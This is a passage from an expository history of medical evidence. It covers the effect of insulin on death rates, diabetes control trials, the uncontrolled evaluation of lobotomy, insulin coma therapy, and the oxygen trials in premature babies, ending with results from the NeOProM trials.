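*Mortality in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Secrest, Washington and Orchard, gives death rates from Joslin's clinic in Boston for diabetic children under ten, before and after insulin. The rates are per 1,000 person-years, where one person-year is one child followed for one year. The last column divides the rate for 1914–22, the last period before insulin, by the rate for each later period.

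| Period | Deaths per 1,000 person-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1897–1914 | 824 | |
| 1914–22 | 386 | |
| 1922–26 | 61 | 6.3 |
| 1926–29 | 19 | 20 |
| 1929–38 | 8.1 | 48 |

About a third of the children would die within a year at the 1914–22 rate, compared with about one in 50 at the 1926–29 rate.

Insulin does not pass the test in its first four years, when the ratio was 6.3, below the required 10. Supplies were short at first, and doctors were still learning how to use the hormone. By 1926–29 the ratio was 20. Antibiotics cannot explain the fall, because they did not arrive until the 1940s. But the longer the period after 1922, the more other improvements in care get counted as effects of insulin.

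The clinic's patients may also have changed. Secrest and colleagues warn that a famous clinic does not attract typical patients. Portuese and Orchard, in *Mortality in Insulin-Dependent Diabetes*, note that the figures leave out deaths within a week of the first visit or of leaving hospital. If news of insulin brought children to Boston earlier in their illness, the death rate would have fallen somewhat even if the drug were useless, but it is hard to believe that it would have fallen twentyfold.

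In the same table, the death rate fell from 824 before 1914 to 386 in the years when Joslin mostly used the starvation diet, a ratio of 2.1. Earlier diagnosis or better nursing could account for all of that improvement.

Ketones disappeared from Thompson's urine within a day, which was better evidence for insulin than death rates were. Death rates average over several years and over patients who received good and bad care. A physician who waited for the death rate to pass the threshold would have waited until the late 1920s.

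### Where the rule fails

The rule works best for a fast effect on a condition that is stable or steadily getting worse, because then anyone can predict what would happen without treatment. A cold goes away by itself, and asthma, eczema and depression come and go. A patient with one of these who takes a pill on a bad day will often feel better the next week, whatever the pill contains. Schizophrenia also fluctuates, which made it easy for psychiatrists to overrate the benefit of the comas they later induced in patients with large doses of insulin.

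Slow effects are also hard to judge. A hearing aid improves hearing at once, so no trial is needed to show it. Its effect on the wearer's social life appears gradually, among many other changes, and Glasziou and colleagues think a randomised trial is the most reliable way to detect it.

Many physicians misjudged two treatments with ratios of only about 2. Women who took hormones after menopause had fewer heart attacks than women who did not, and people who consumed more beta carotene, a substance found in carrots, had less lung cancer. Physicians credited the hormones and the beta carotene, but randomised trials later found that hormone replacement did not prevent heart attacks and that beta carotene pills increased lung cancer in smokers. People who take hormones or eat many vegetables tend to be healthier in other ways, and this selection can easily produce a twofold difference.

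Even a very large ratio can mislead if doctors report only their successes. Glasziou and colleagues describe a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The child's mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within 10 seconds after at least two hours without moving, a ratio of 1,440. In the only published series of cases, the method worked for 15 of 19 children. That is still good evidence, but the single case could not have shown how often the method fails.

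The rule also applies only to the effect that somebody measured, so it would not have exposed a hidden harm like thalidomide's.

### How tightly to control blood sugar

Insulin kept patients alive long enough to develop other illnesses. Leonard Thompson died at 27 of complications of diabetes. Of 123 Toronto children who developed diabetes between 1922 and 1931, 47% died during a follow-up of up to 25 years, most of them from coma. Later, as fewer patients died in comas, long-term damage to the heart, blood vessels and kidneys became the main cause of death. By the 1960s it accounted for 77% of deaths at Joslin's clinic, up from 25% just before insulin. Many survivors lost their sight or the feeling in their feet.

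Physicians disagreed for decades about whether this damage was an unavoidable part of the disease or whether keeping blood sugar closer to normal would prevent it. Watching patients could not settle the question because the damage takes years to appear and some patients escape it. Also, patients who control their sugar carefully may be more careful about smoking, food and visits to the doctor.

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) settled much of the question. *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993) reports the results. The investigators randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to conventional treatment, with one or two insulin injections a day, or to intensive treatment, with a pump or at least three injections a day and frequent blood tests. At the start, 726 had no damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer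 of the eye, and 715 had mild damage.

After an average of 6.5 years, intensive treatment had reduced the risk of developing retinal damage by 76% (95% confidence interval 62% to 85%). Among patients who already had mild damage, it slowed progression by 54%. It also reduced nerve damage by 60%. But severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) became two to three times as common. A 76% reduction is a risk ratio of about 4, which is too small to meet the rule of Glasziou and colleagues, even though the treatment saved many people's sight.

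Type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to its own insulin, usually begins in adulthood, and heart disease is a common cause of death among people who have it. The ACCORD trial, which reported in 2008, tested whether tight control would also help these people. It enrolled more than 10,000 patients at high risk of heart disease and tracked their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* explains that doctors aimed for a level below 6.0% in one randomly chosen half of the patients and for 7.0% to 7.9% in the other half.

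The investigators stopped the intensive treatment early because 257 patients receiving it had died, compared with 203 on standard treatment. The death rate was 22% higher with intensive treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 46%, so the true increase may have been very small or quite large. The groups did not differ clearly in the trial's main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. Hypoglycaemia was the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that it could explain few of the deaths.

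The two trials do not contradict each other. The DCCT mainly measured damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves in people with type 1 diabetes. ACCORD tested a very low blood sugar target in people with type 2 who were already at high risk, and counted deaths and heart disease. More people died in the group with the lower target, which shows that HbA1c is an unreliable surrogate for survival in such patients. A physician who treated 100 of them intensively for three and a half years would have seen about five deaths instead of the four expected with standard treatment, and would have had no reason to suspect the treatment.

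## Lobotomy

Between 1935 and the mid-1950s, surgeons damaged the frontal lobes of tens of thousands of psychiatric patients, based on psychiatrists' judgements of how patients behaved after the operation. Psychiatrists relied on behaviour because they had no measurement for most mental illness comparable to urine sugar, which doctors could use to judge insulin.

The frontal lobes lie behind the forehead and take part in planning, initiative and emotion. In a lobotomy, which British doctors called leucotomy, the operator cuts some of the nerve fibres that connect these lobes to the rest of the brain. The fibres do not grow back, so doctors cannot undo a harmful lobotomy the way they can stop a harmful drug.

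### The asylums of the 1930s

A 1937 report counted about 450,000 patients in 477 American psychiatric institutions. Nearly half had lived there for five years or more, and psychiatric patients filled 55% of the country's hospital beds. Crowding and poor hygiene spread tuberculosis and other infections. According to an estimate cited in *Neurologist Egas Moniz is often regarded as the founder of psychosurgery*, these diseases killed about 18% of manic-depressive patients and 25% of those with schizophrenia over a 15-year stay. The Second World War made conditions worse. According to the broadcaster TVO, Ontario hospitals lost staff while more patients needed intensive treatment, and psychiatrists wanted an efficient way to send people home.

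The available treatments were harsh. Psychiatrists gave patients malaria to treat syphilis of the brain, put them into comas with insulin, and caused convulsions with drugs or, from 1938, with electricity. Kotowicz (2005), in *Gottlieb Burckhardt and Egas Moniz*, points out that the malaria and insulin treatments at least grew out of doctors' observations of psychiatric patients. Lobotomy, by contrast, came from a neurologist with almost no experience of such patients.

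Egas Moniz of Lisbon was a former foreign minister who had become famous for a method of X-raying the blood vessels of the brain. He had spent three years developing it, starting with animals and corpses. By his own account, he prepared for lobotomy with two years of "solitary meditation". Moniz supposed that obsessive thoughts arise when connections between nerve cells become fixed, and that cutting the connections would free the patient. Since he supposed that the cells themselves would look normal, examining a brain could not disprove his theory, and the only possible evidence was what happened to the patients.

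### Moniz's first 20 patients

In November 1935 the neurosurgeon Almeida Lima operated on the first of 20 patients from a Lisbon asylum. Moniz directed the operations but could not perform them, because gout had deformed his hands. Lima drilled holes in each patient's skull. In ten patients he injected alcohol to destroy the fibres, and in the other ten he used a leucotome, a thin tube with a wire loop that cut a core of tissue when he turned the tube. Moniz reported the two methods as a single series. Lima finished in February 1936, and Moniz presented the results in Paris on 3 March.

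| Diagnosis | Patients | Cured | Improved | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious melancholia | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Schizophrenia | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Other | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Moniz published these ratings himself, after ordering a former student, the psychiatrist Barahona Fernandes, to examine the patients. The scale had three grades and no fixed standard for choosing between them. The final examinations took place days or weeks after surgery. According to dates Kotowicz collected, 11 of the 20 patients left Moniz's clinic within nine days of arriving. Moniz declared the first patient cured, but she never left the asylum.

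Moniz also compared the patients only with their earlier selves. Severe depression often lifts without treatment, and one of the 20 patients had been ill for only four weeks. Schizophrenia is more persistent, and none of the seven patients who had it recovered. Natural recovery alone would produce this pattern, but so would a real effect of the operation on anxiety. Only a comparison with similar patients who did not have the operation could have distinguished the two explanations.

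Moniz also reported no deaths. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* notes that in 1937 he called the operation "always safe" without citing any adverse events. The death rate in later British figures was about 4%. At that rate, a series of 20 patients would have a 44% chance of no deaths. Almost all of Moniz's patients suffered complications, including vomiting, incontinence, apathy and confusion, which he described as temporary.

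José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who ran the asylum, had supplied the patients and took them back afterwards, so he could observe them for longer than Moniz had. He refused to supply any more. At a meeting in Paris in July 1936, he described the patients as "diminished" and suggested that their calm was a reaction to injury, like that of soldiers with head wounds. Moniz put this down to professional jealousy, and Cid did resent a neurologist's intrusion into psychiatry. Longer observation of the same patients could have settled who was right, but Moniz did not attempt it.

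### From Lisbon to the Nobel Prize

Moniz reported that 14 patients had improved and none had died, which persuaded doctors who doubted his theory. In September 1936 the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts performed the first American lobotomy in Washington. They soon developed their own version, in which Watts worked through holes in the sides of the skull. This operation required a surgeon and an operating theatre, and most state hospitals had neither.

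Freeman wanted an operation that psychiatrists could do themselves. In 1946 he began performing transorbital lobotomies, adapting an Italian method. He made the patient unconscious with electric shocks, placed a spike resembling an ice pick under the eyelid, drove it through the thin bone of the eye socket with a mallet, and swung it to cut the brain fibres behind it. The operation could take less than ten minutes. Freeman used it on people with fairly mild disorders, for whom he would not have recommended opening the skull. Watts objected, and their partnership ended.

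American surgeons performed 684 lobotomies from 1940 to 1944 and 5,074 in 1949 alone. By 1951 the total had passed 18,000. In a 1951 study, nearly 60% of the American patients were women. Surgeons in Britain had performed only seven lobotomies before 1942, but more than 10,000 people in England and Wales had one between 1942 and 1954.

Doctors from 26 countries met in Lisbon in 1948 for the first international congress on psychosurgery. The Brazilian delegation was pleased with its results, although only 21 of 143 patients with schizophrenia (15%) had made what it called a complete or social recovery. A Brazilian doctor also described operations on nine children, two of whom died of bleeding. The Brazilians proposed Moniz for a Nobel Prize, and he received half of the 1949 prize for medicine. The Swedish neurosurgeon Herbert Olivecrona, whose recommendation had helped decide the award, gave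 the speech at the ceremony and stressed that many of the patients were difficult and a danger to the people around them.

### How promoters measured success

Freeman's own study, *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, describes 3,000 patients and reports that five to ten years after the standard operation, about 70% of those with schizophrenia, 80% of those with mood disorders and 90% of those with neuroses were functioning outside hospital. Freeman had staked his career on the operation and had a strong incentive to interpret doubtful cases generously. A more serious problem is that the reported success rate was twice as high for private patients as for patients in state hospitals. Private patients probably had milder illnesses and families able to take them home. If such differences could double the success rate, a high rate was weak evidence that the operation worked.

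Living outside hospital was also a surrogate outcome. It depended on whether relatives would take the patient back, and a passive person is easier to look after than an agitated one. Freeman described a 29-year-old woman after her lobotomy as a "smiling, lazy, and satisfactory patient with the personality of an oyster". She could not remember his name and kept pouring coffee from an empty pot.

Doctors often counted quieter behaviour as improvement in patients who stayed in hospital. In one series of chronic patients, about two-thirds of those still in hospital were rated as improved because they were less aggressive or destructive, soiled themselves less, or had stopped refusing food. The mathematician Norbert Wiener remarked in 1948 that lobotomy made custodial care easier, and that killing the patients would make it easier still. Some of the changes surely mattered to the patients as well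 as to the nurses, but a sedated or exhausted patient would also have scored well on most of these measures.

Early ratings also missed later outcomes. In 1936, Moniz's assistant Diogo Furtado presented encouraging results in Paris from a second group of 21 patients. Furtado traced them 12 years later and found relapses, epileptic seizures and many early deaths. He reported this at the Lisbon congress, a year before Moniz won the Nobel Prize, and became a firm opponent of the operation. Moniz said he first learned of the findings at the congress, so he had apparently not checked on the patients in those 12 years.

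The most common harm was that patients lost initiative and their emotions became shallower. A British writer of the time, quoted in *Family influence and psychiatric care*, thought that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". A three-grade scale from cured to unchanged could not record this loss, and a patient who no longer worried about anything might well be rated as cured. Even the harms that doctors did count could be left out of their overall judgment. *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* (1951) reported significant improvement in 50% to 60% of suitable patients, although only about 37% went home. It put the frequency of seizures at 10% to 15% and considered them "not a burdensome complication".

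Many hospitals obtained similar results. *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)* (Swayze, 1995) found a large number of uncontrolled studies that reported considerable benefit in at least a third of patients. These studies shared the same faults and so repeated the same bias, although their agreement looked like confirmation.

### Comparisons with similar patients

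In 1961 Tooth and Newton published the largest survey of lobotomy, covering British patients operated on from 1942 to 1954. More than 40% had recovered or greatly improved, and about a quarter had not changed. The operation had killed about 4%, or some 400 people in a group of 10,000. The survey had no comparison group, so it could not show how many of the 40% would have improved without the operation.

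Doctors believed they knew how their patients would fare without the operation, because they chose patients who seemed to have no other hope. *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) gives the usual British criteria. Patients had failed to respond to other treatment, had "negligible chances of spontaneous improvement", and had usually kept some emotional tension or interest in other people. The last criterion favoured responsive patients, who may have had a better outlook than the typical long-stay patient. Checking the doctors' pessimism required following patients who met the same criteria but did not have the operation.

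The Columbia-Greystone project of 1947 was an early attempt at a controlled study. Researchers from Columbia University selected 48 long-stay patients at a New Jersey state hospital. Surgeons removed small areas of frontal cortex from 24 of them, and the other 24 served as a comparison group. Psychologists found no lasting loss on intelligence tests, but these tests give the patient a task, so they provide little evidence about whether he would start one unprompted. The groups were also small. If six of the comparison patients had gone home, about 14 of the operated patients would have had to go home to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

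In a larger British comparison, a psychiatrist at Runwell Hospital in Essex matched 198 leucotomised patients with 198 who had received other treatment. He searched national records for patients who had left and later entered another mental hospital, so that a relapse elsewhere would not count as a success. The Spectator (1959) reported that the operation appeared to have little influence on the course of illness, and that it neither improved the chance of discharge nor reduced the chance of readmission. With groups of this size, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points in discharges, but it was unlikely to miss a benefit as large as promoters described.

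In 1964 McKenzie and Kaczanowski published a five-year comparison of leucotomised patients in Ontario with matched patients who had not had the operation. They too found little difference in how many left hospital. McKenzie, a neurosurgeon, had performed many leucotomies himself, so any bias in his judgement would probably have favoured the operation. Doctors can measure their own results honestly, but a comparison group and an outcome that leaves little to opinion make this easier.

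Matching patients could still conceal a real benefit. If surgeons operated on those whom nothing else had helped, the operated group may have been sicker in ways the case notes did not show. *A Progress Study* addressed this problem and favored drawing its comparison group from patients whom doctors had also selected for lobotomy. Randomly choosing which of these patients had surgery would have been better still.

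*Prefrontal Lobotomy and Transorbital Leucotomy* compares two versions of the operation in 175 patients. It reports about the same benefit from both, with fewer deaths, seizures and personality changes after the transorbital method. It also reports many failures, frequent relapses and no valid way to predict who would benefit. It concludes that surgeons should choose the operation that damages the brain least, but the similar benefit also raises the question of whether patients would have done as well with no damage at all.

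### Why the operation declined

As early as 1939, Soviet reviewers of Freeman and Watts's work had noted that fear, depression and agitation often pass without any operation, which was the central weakness of the evidence. The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in December 1950 as contrary to the principles of humanity. The ban had political motives too. Vasily Gilyarovsky, the psychiatrist behind it, attacked the theory as a crude American import, though Moniz was Portuguese and had come to cite the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov in its support. The critics were right to doubt the results, but they had not run a controlled comparison either.

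In most countries, lobotomy declined without a ban. French psychiatrists began using chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for psychosis, in 1952, and it went on sale in the United States in 1954. It calmed agitated patients without surgery, and a doctor who disliked its effects could stop it. Chlorpromazine cannot explain the whole decline, because American operations had already peaked in 1949. The Runwell and Ontario comparisons appeared after the drug was already in wide use, too late to protect most patients.

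Chlorpromazine also distorted the later follow-ups. Some patients who had a lobotomy in 1948 and were living at home in 1956 may have left hospital because of the drug, but they would count as successes of the operation in Freeman's figures.

### Whether nothing else was on offer

Defenders of lobotomy argue that some patients improved and that the alternative was a lifetime in an asylum. The writer in The Spectator described a woman who might otherwise have died of exhaustion, and for whom the operation was "as far as one could see, a life-saving measure". Years later, little troubled her except a dislike of rooms furnished in red. The writer added that she was only one case. Because psychiatric illness fluctuates, the rule that justified trusting insulin without a trial cannot be used to determine whether the operation saved her.

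The defence is strongest for patients like her, who were in extreme distress after every other treatment had failed. It does not cover Moniz's patient who had been ill for four weeks, or the people with mild disorders whom Freeman treated through the eye socket. The defence is also weaker for severe depression after 1938, because electric shock treatment could then relieve the illness without cutting the brain.

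The risk of the operation should be weighed against the danger of staying in an asylum. If infections killed 25% of patients with schizophrenia over 15 years, the risk was about 1.9% a year, so a 4% chance of dying from the operation equaled about two years of that risk. Accepting it could have made sense for a patient who would go home as a result, but the Runwell study found no improvement in the chance of discharge. A patient who had the operation and stayed in the asylum would have faced both risks.

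The lack of alternatives was also a poor reason for not having a comparison group. American surgeons operated on 684 people from 1940 to 1944, while hundreds of thousands remained in psychiatric hospitals, so most candidates would have had to wait anyway. Doctors could have chosen who got surgery at random, as Hill did with streptomycin when it was scarce, and asked a psychiatrist not involved in the operations to rate both groups.

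### Insulin coma therapy

Psychiatrists did eventually run such a trial for another drastic treatment of the same period. In the 1930s Manfred Sakel, a Viennese physician, introduced insulin coma therapy after noticing that accidental comas quieted agitated patients. On most days for weeks, nurses gave patients with schizophrenia enough insulin to cause a coma, then revived them with sugar. Some patients died, but hospitals set up special units for the treatment and reported many recoveries.

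In 1953 the British psychiatrist Harold Bourne argued in *The Lancet* that these recoveries were weak evidence that the treatment worked. The units preferred patients who had fallen ill recently, many of whom would have recovered anyway, and gave them far more attention than an ordinary ward could. Bourne's critics could reply that they had seen patients recover after the treatment.

In 1957, Ackner and colleagues randomly assigned 50 patients with schizophrenia to insulin comas or to unconsciousness produced by barbiturates, a class of sedatives. Both groups otherwise followed the same routine, with the same nursing and attention. They did about equally well, which suggested that insulin itself contributed little.

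With 25 patients in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. But insulin coma was dangerous and took a lot of nursing time, and by then chlorpromazine was available on any ward. Hospitals closed their insulin units over the following years.

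## Oxygen for premature babies

The 1957 trial of insulin comas suggested that a common treatment did little good. A few years earlier, two trials had found that extra oxygen, a common treatment for premature babies, was blinding thousands of children. Doctors then gave much less oxygen, which probably killed some of the babies who needed it. Trials published since 2010 have measured this trade-off between blindness and death, and one of them led to a public dispute over what parents should have been told.

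### How extra oxygen became routine

A premature baby's lungs may be too immature to supply enough oxygen. The baby's skin then turns blue, and by 1900 doctors were recommending oxygen for babies in this state. Neonatology on the Web's *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, a history by the American paediatrician William Silverman, reports that survival at one Chicago hospital rose from 68% in 1927–29 to 79% in 1931–33, after the hospital opened an oxygen unit. But survival had already risen from 52% to 68% without the unit, so oxygen may have contributed little.

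In 1942 researchers in Detroit gave doctors a reason to use oxygen on premature babies who were not blue. Healthy premature babies often breathe irregularly. When the researchers put 28 of them in 70% oxygen, compared with 21% in ordinary air, 23 began to breathe regularly. The researchers warned that they had no proof that regular breathing was better. Another study that year found low oxygen in the blood of premature babies whose skin looked normal. Many premature babies who survived had brain damage, and doctors suspected that a hidden shortage of oxygen caused it. They came to use regular breathing as a surrogate for enough oxygen reaching the brain. After the war, manufacturers built closed incubators that could hold high concentrations of oxygen for weeks.

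### An epidemic of blindness

In February 1941 the Boston paediatrician Stewart Clifford visited a three-month-old girl who had been born prematurely and was developing well but seemed unable to see. He saw a second case within a week. Physicians named the disease retrolental fibroplasia, meaning scar tissue behind the lens, but it is now called retinopathy of prematurity. By 1953 it had blinded about 10,000 children, 7,000 of them in the United States, although these totals are educated guesses.

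Oxygen seemed an unlikely cause of the blindness. Day (1980), in *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, recalls that incubators had always come with an oxygen tank, and the early ones had not blinded anyone. In toxicity tests, newborn animals thrived in pure oxygen that their mothers could not tolerate for long. A baby who had received oxygen for a day also might show no abnormal blood vessels in the eye for weeks.

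The disease even looked like a result of too little oxygen, because abnormal blood vessels spread through the retina as they do in tissue that is short of oxygen. Thaddeus Szewczyk, an Illinois ophthalmologist, reported that 19 babies developed early signs after coming off oxygen abruptly, and that all of them improved within a day of going back on it. Nobody yet knew that about three-quarters of early cases clear up without treatment.

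Comparisons between babies were hard to interpret. A Boston survey of 53 affected and 298 unaffected children found that the affected ones had spent longer in oxygen. But the smallest and sickest babies received the most oxygen, so their poor health could have explained the difference. The rise in blindness in Boston had also matched the use of vitamins and iron more closely than the use of oxygen.

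Comparisons between hospitals gave conflicting results. In Melbourne, the disease affected 19% of babies at a hospital that used oxygen freely and 7% at two that used less. In Paris, scarring occurred in 6% of babies given continuous oxygen and 8% of those given very little. Neonatology on the Web recounts that Charity Hospital in New Orleans gave premature babies oxygen for at least four weeks, yet doctors who examined or traced 96 of them found no cases. The hospital had not measured how much oxygen the babies breathed. According to Day, most of the oxygen probably escaped through incubator vents that the staff kept open.

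### Other suspected causes

By 1952 researchers had proposed more than 50 causes of the disease, including light, a virus, iron, added vitamins and a lack of vitamin E, and had formally examined about half of them. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, the ophthalmologists William and Ella Owens gave vitamin E to alternate babies. None of the 11 treated babies developed the disease, compared with 5 of the 15 untreated. If the vitamin did nothing, all five cases would still fall in the untreated group about one time in 22. Researchers testing some 25 suspected causes could expect about one such result by chance. Senior colleagues persuaded the couple to abandon the trial and treat every baby, but nine other groups failed to reproduce the result.

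Silverman's own false lead was ACTH, a hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands. According to Neonatology on the Web, his team in New York gave it to 31 babies with early signs of the disease. Only four lost the sight of one or both eyes, while six of seven untreated babies at another hospital went completely blind. The ratio of these rates is 6.6, large but below the threshold of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues later proposed for trusting a result without a trial.

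Silverman's team had seen two babies recover without the hormone, so they ran a trial, drawing marbles from a box to decide which babies received it. About a third of the 15 treated babies went blind in at least one eye, compared with a fifth of the 18 untreated, and more of the treated babies died. The hormone's apparent early success had been natural recovery. The team told parents that the treatment was uncertain, but did not ask them to consent to random assignment.

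### Two trials of oxygen

Leroy Hoeck, who ran the nursery at Gallinger Municipal Hospital in Washington, wondered whether oxygen was harming the babies' eyes. Arnall Patz, a trainee ophthalmologist there, thought this unlikely until he read about oxygen's toxic effects on cells. When the two applied for a $4,000 grant to test the idea, reviewers feared that babies in the low-oxygen group would die. Patz and Hoeck promised to give every baby enough oxygen to stay a healthy pink.

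In one trial, babies who weighed less than 1.6 kg at birth were assigned alternately to two groups. One group received 65–70% oxygen for four to seven weeks, and the other received less than 40% for one day to two weeks. The first year's results, published in 1952, covered 65 babies. Severe disease developed in 7 of the 28 on high oxygen and none of the 37 on low oxygen. If the oxygen level made no difference, all seven cases would fall in the high-oxygen group by chance fewer than two times in a thousand.

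The trial had weaknesses. Staff could predict each assignment, 11 other babies had dropped out, and the report did not give the number of deaths. Some older nurses, convinced that low oxygen would kill the babies, secretly turned the oxygen up at night and back down in the morning. Their interference would have made the groups more alike, so it cannot explain the result.

Norman Ashton in London soon found a mechanism by exposing newborn kittens to high levels of oxygen. The oxygen narrowed and then destroyed the growing vessels of the retina. When the kittens returned to ordinary air, the retina was short of oxygen and new vessels grew wildly. Excess oxygen in the incubator therefore led to a lack of oxygen in the eye, which explained why the disease had looked like the result of an oxygen shortage.

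In early 1953 American specialists met to plan a larger trial. Some thought the case against oxygen was already so strong that another trial would be immoral, while others feared that less oxygen would cause deaths and brain damage. They agreed on the Cooperative Study, which ran in 18 hospitals from July 1953 to June 1954 and enrolled 786 babies who weighed 1.5 kg or less.

In the first three months, the organisers assigned babies at random in sets of three and sent each assignment by telegram. One baby in each set received routine oxygen, at more than 50% for 28 days. The other two received curtailed oxygen, at no more than 50% and only when a doctor judged it necessary. Austin Bradford Hill, who designed the streptomycin trial, had suggested this ratio to limit how many babies were exposed to the suspected cause. Once 68 babies had received routine oxygen and the death rates looked similar,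 all later babies received curtailed oxygen. The table shows the results for the 586 babies who survived and had adequate eye examinations.

| | Routine oxygen | Curtailed oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal blood vessels | 38 of 53 (72%) | 178 of 533 (33%) |
| Scarring, single babies | 8 of 47 (17%) | 20 of 425 (5%) |
| Scarring, twins and triplets | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15 of 108 (14%) |
| Scarring, all babies | 12 of 53 (23%) | 35 of 533 (7%) |

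Routine oxygen more than tripled the rate of scarring compared with curtailed oxygen. The comparison was only partly randomised, because most of the babies on curtailed oxygen entered after random assignment had ended. But the result agreed with Patz's trial and Ashton's experiments on kittens, and few doctors doubted it. According to Silverman's *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia* (1977), doctors cut back on oxygen within a year, and the epidemic ended.

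### Deaths the trial did not count

The Cooperative Study enrolled only babies who had survived for 48 hours. The planners reasoned that babies who died earlier would provide no information about eye disease, and nurses were more willing to restrict oxygen after the first two days. According to Neonatology on the Web, 634 babies in this weight range died in the same hospitals before they could enter the trial, and 166 died after enrolling. The trial therefore left out about four in five of the deaths, and those deaths occurred in the days when a lack of oxygen is most dangerous.

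The trial's death counts were weak evidence that restricting oxygen was safe. During the period of random assignment, 36 of 144 babies on restricted oxygen died (25%), compared with 15 of 68 on routine oxygen (22%). The risk ratio was 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.92, so the data are consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in the risk of death to a near doubling.

A smaller trial at Bellevue Hospital in New York, published in 1954, had the same problem. Of 40 babies on low oxygen, 12 died (30%), compared with 9 of 45 on high oxygen (20%). The investigators attributed the difference to chance and concluded that restricting oxygen seemed harmless. A later analysis found that a trial of this size had only a one-in-eight chance of detecting a 50% increase in deaths. An 80% chance would have required 626 babies.

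### The 40% rule

In April 1954, before the Cooperative Study reported its results, New York City's health department sent hospitals a circular advising them to give premature babies oxygen only as needed and never above 40%. The department's advisers had made an exception for babies who were struggling to breathe, but the circular left this out. The state's health department set the same limit in February 1955, and others followed. Lawsuits over blindness gave doctors another reason to follow the limit.

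The rule was stricter than the treatment in the Cooperative Study, which had allowed 50% oxygen. It was also a poor way to protect babies' eyes, because the study had found that the risk depended on how long a baby received oxygen and that no concentration was safe. V. Everett Kinsey, who had coordinated the study, warned doctors about this in a letter. In 1957 a doctor, Harry Gordon, pointed out that the study had missed the first 48 hours after birth. Most doctors ignored both warnings.

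The first sign of harm came from Johns Hopkins. In 1944–48, when babies there received oxygen freely, 8% died in their first six days. In 1954–58, under the new policy, 13% died, and deaths from the most common lung disease of premature babies rose from 17 to 56. Neonatology on the Web reports that the two investigators concluded only that some babies might need more oxygen. Their caution was justified because much else could have changed in ten years.

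A British follow-up of children born before 31 weeks found that those who had spent longer in oxygen had more eye disease but less spastic diplegia, a stiffness of the legs caused by brain damage. By the early 1960s doctors could measure oxygen in small samples of blood. They found that many babies with breathing trouble were short of oxygen even while breathing it at 40%, and they began to give such babies more.

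### Cross's estimate

In 1973 Kenneth Cross, of the London Hospital Medical College, tried to estimate how many babies had died because of oxygen restriction. In England and Wales, deaths on the day of birth had fallen steadily until the early 1950s, when the decline slowed. Cross extended the earlier trend and found just over 700 more deaths a year than it predicted. Restriction had prevented about 50 cases of blindness a year. Cross concluded that some 16 babies may have died for each child whose sight was saved, although these rounded figures give 14.

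Bolton and Cross (1974), in *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental Fibroplasia*, tested the idea on American data. If a lack of oxygen was responsible, the trend should have changed mainly among small babies. It did in New York, and the change was greater in the city than in the rest of the state. The city's health department had restricted oxygen ten months before the state's did. Bolton and Cross estimated that there had been more than 20,000 unnecessary deaths in England and Wales since 1950, and more than 150,000 in the United States.

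These totals depend on an estimate of how many babies would have died without the restriction, and a small error in the projected trend grows over time. Suppose the death rate had been falling by 5% a year and the fall slowed to 4% for some unrelated reason. After 15 years, the death rate would be 17% above the projection even if oxygen use had not changed. The American total also starts in 1950, when most American nurseries were still giving oxygen freely, so any excess deaths in the first few years must have had another cause.

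Influenza epidemics occurred in the same period, and doctors gave premature babies two antibacterial drugs that later proved deadly to them. Drugs that took several days to kill would have raised deaths on days one to six after birth, but those deaths kept falling smoothly. That fall is also a problem for Cross's argument, because babies short of oxygen often die on the second or third day.

Restricting oxygen very probably killed babies, since the trends, the blood measurements and the Johns Hopkins figures all support this. The ratio of 16 deaths per case of blindness prevented is much less certain, and Silverman thought the hypothesis impossible to prove. But even if restriction explained only a fifth of the excess deaths Cross estimated, it would have killed about three babies for each case of blindness it prevented.

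### SUPPORT and NeOProM

Doctors now adjust the oxygen they give premature babies according to saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A sensor on the skin measures it continuously. For decades doctors had no good evidence on the best level. *Restricted versus liberal oxygen exposure for preventing morbidity and mortality* (Askie, Henderson-Smart and Ko, 2009) found that the old policy of unrestricted oxygen had possible harms and no clear benefits, but that existing trials could not identify the best range.

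Five groups of investigators therefore ran similar trials in babies born before 28 weeks, comparing an oxygen saturation target of 85–89% with one of 91–95%. They enrolled babies within a day of birth, so the trials counted most early deaths. The American trial, SUPPORT, reported in 2010. According to *NeOProM* (2011), the protocol for pooling the trials, detecting a four-percentage-point rise in death or severe disability would take more than 5,000 babies. HealthDay's *Similar primary outcome for lower O2 sat in extreme preterm* (2018) reports that the pooled analysis, published that year, covered 4,965 babies.

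| Trial | Babies | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Eye disease, lower target | Eye disease, higher target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 1,316 | 19.9% | 16.2% | 8.6% | 17.9% |
| Canadian trial | 1,201 | 16.6% | 15.3% | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| NeOProM, all five | 4,965 | 19.9% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 14.9% |

The first two rows come from *Retinopathy of prematurity*, a review of the trials, and show how many babies had severe eye disease. The NeOProM row shows how many were treated for it.

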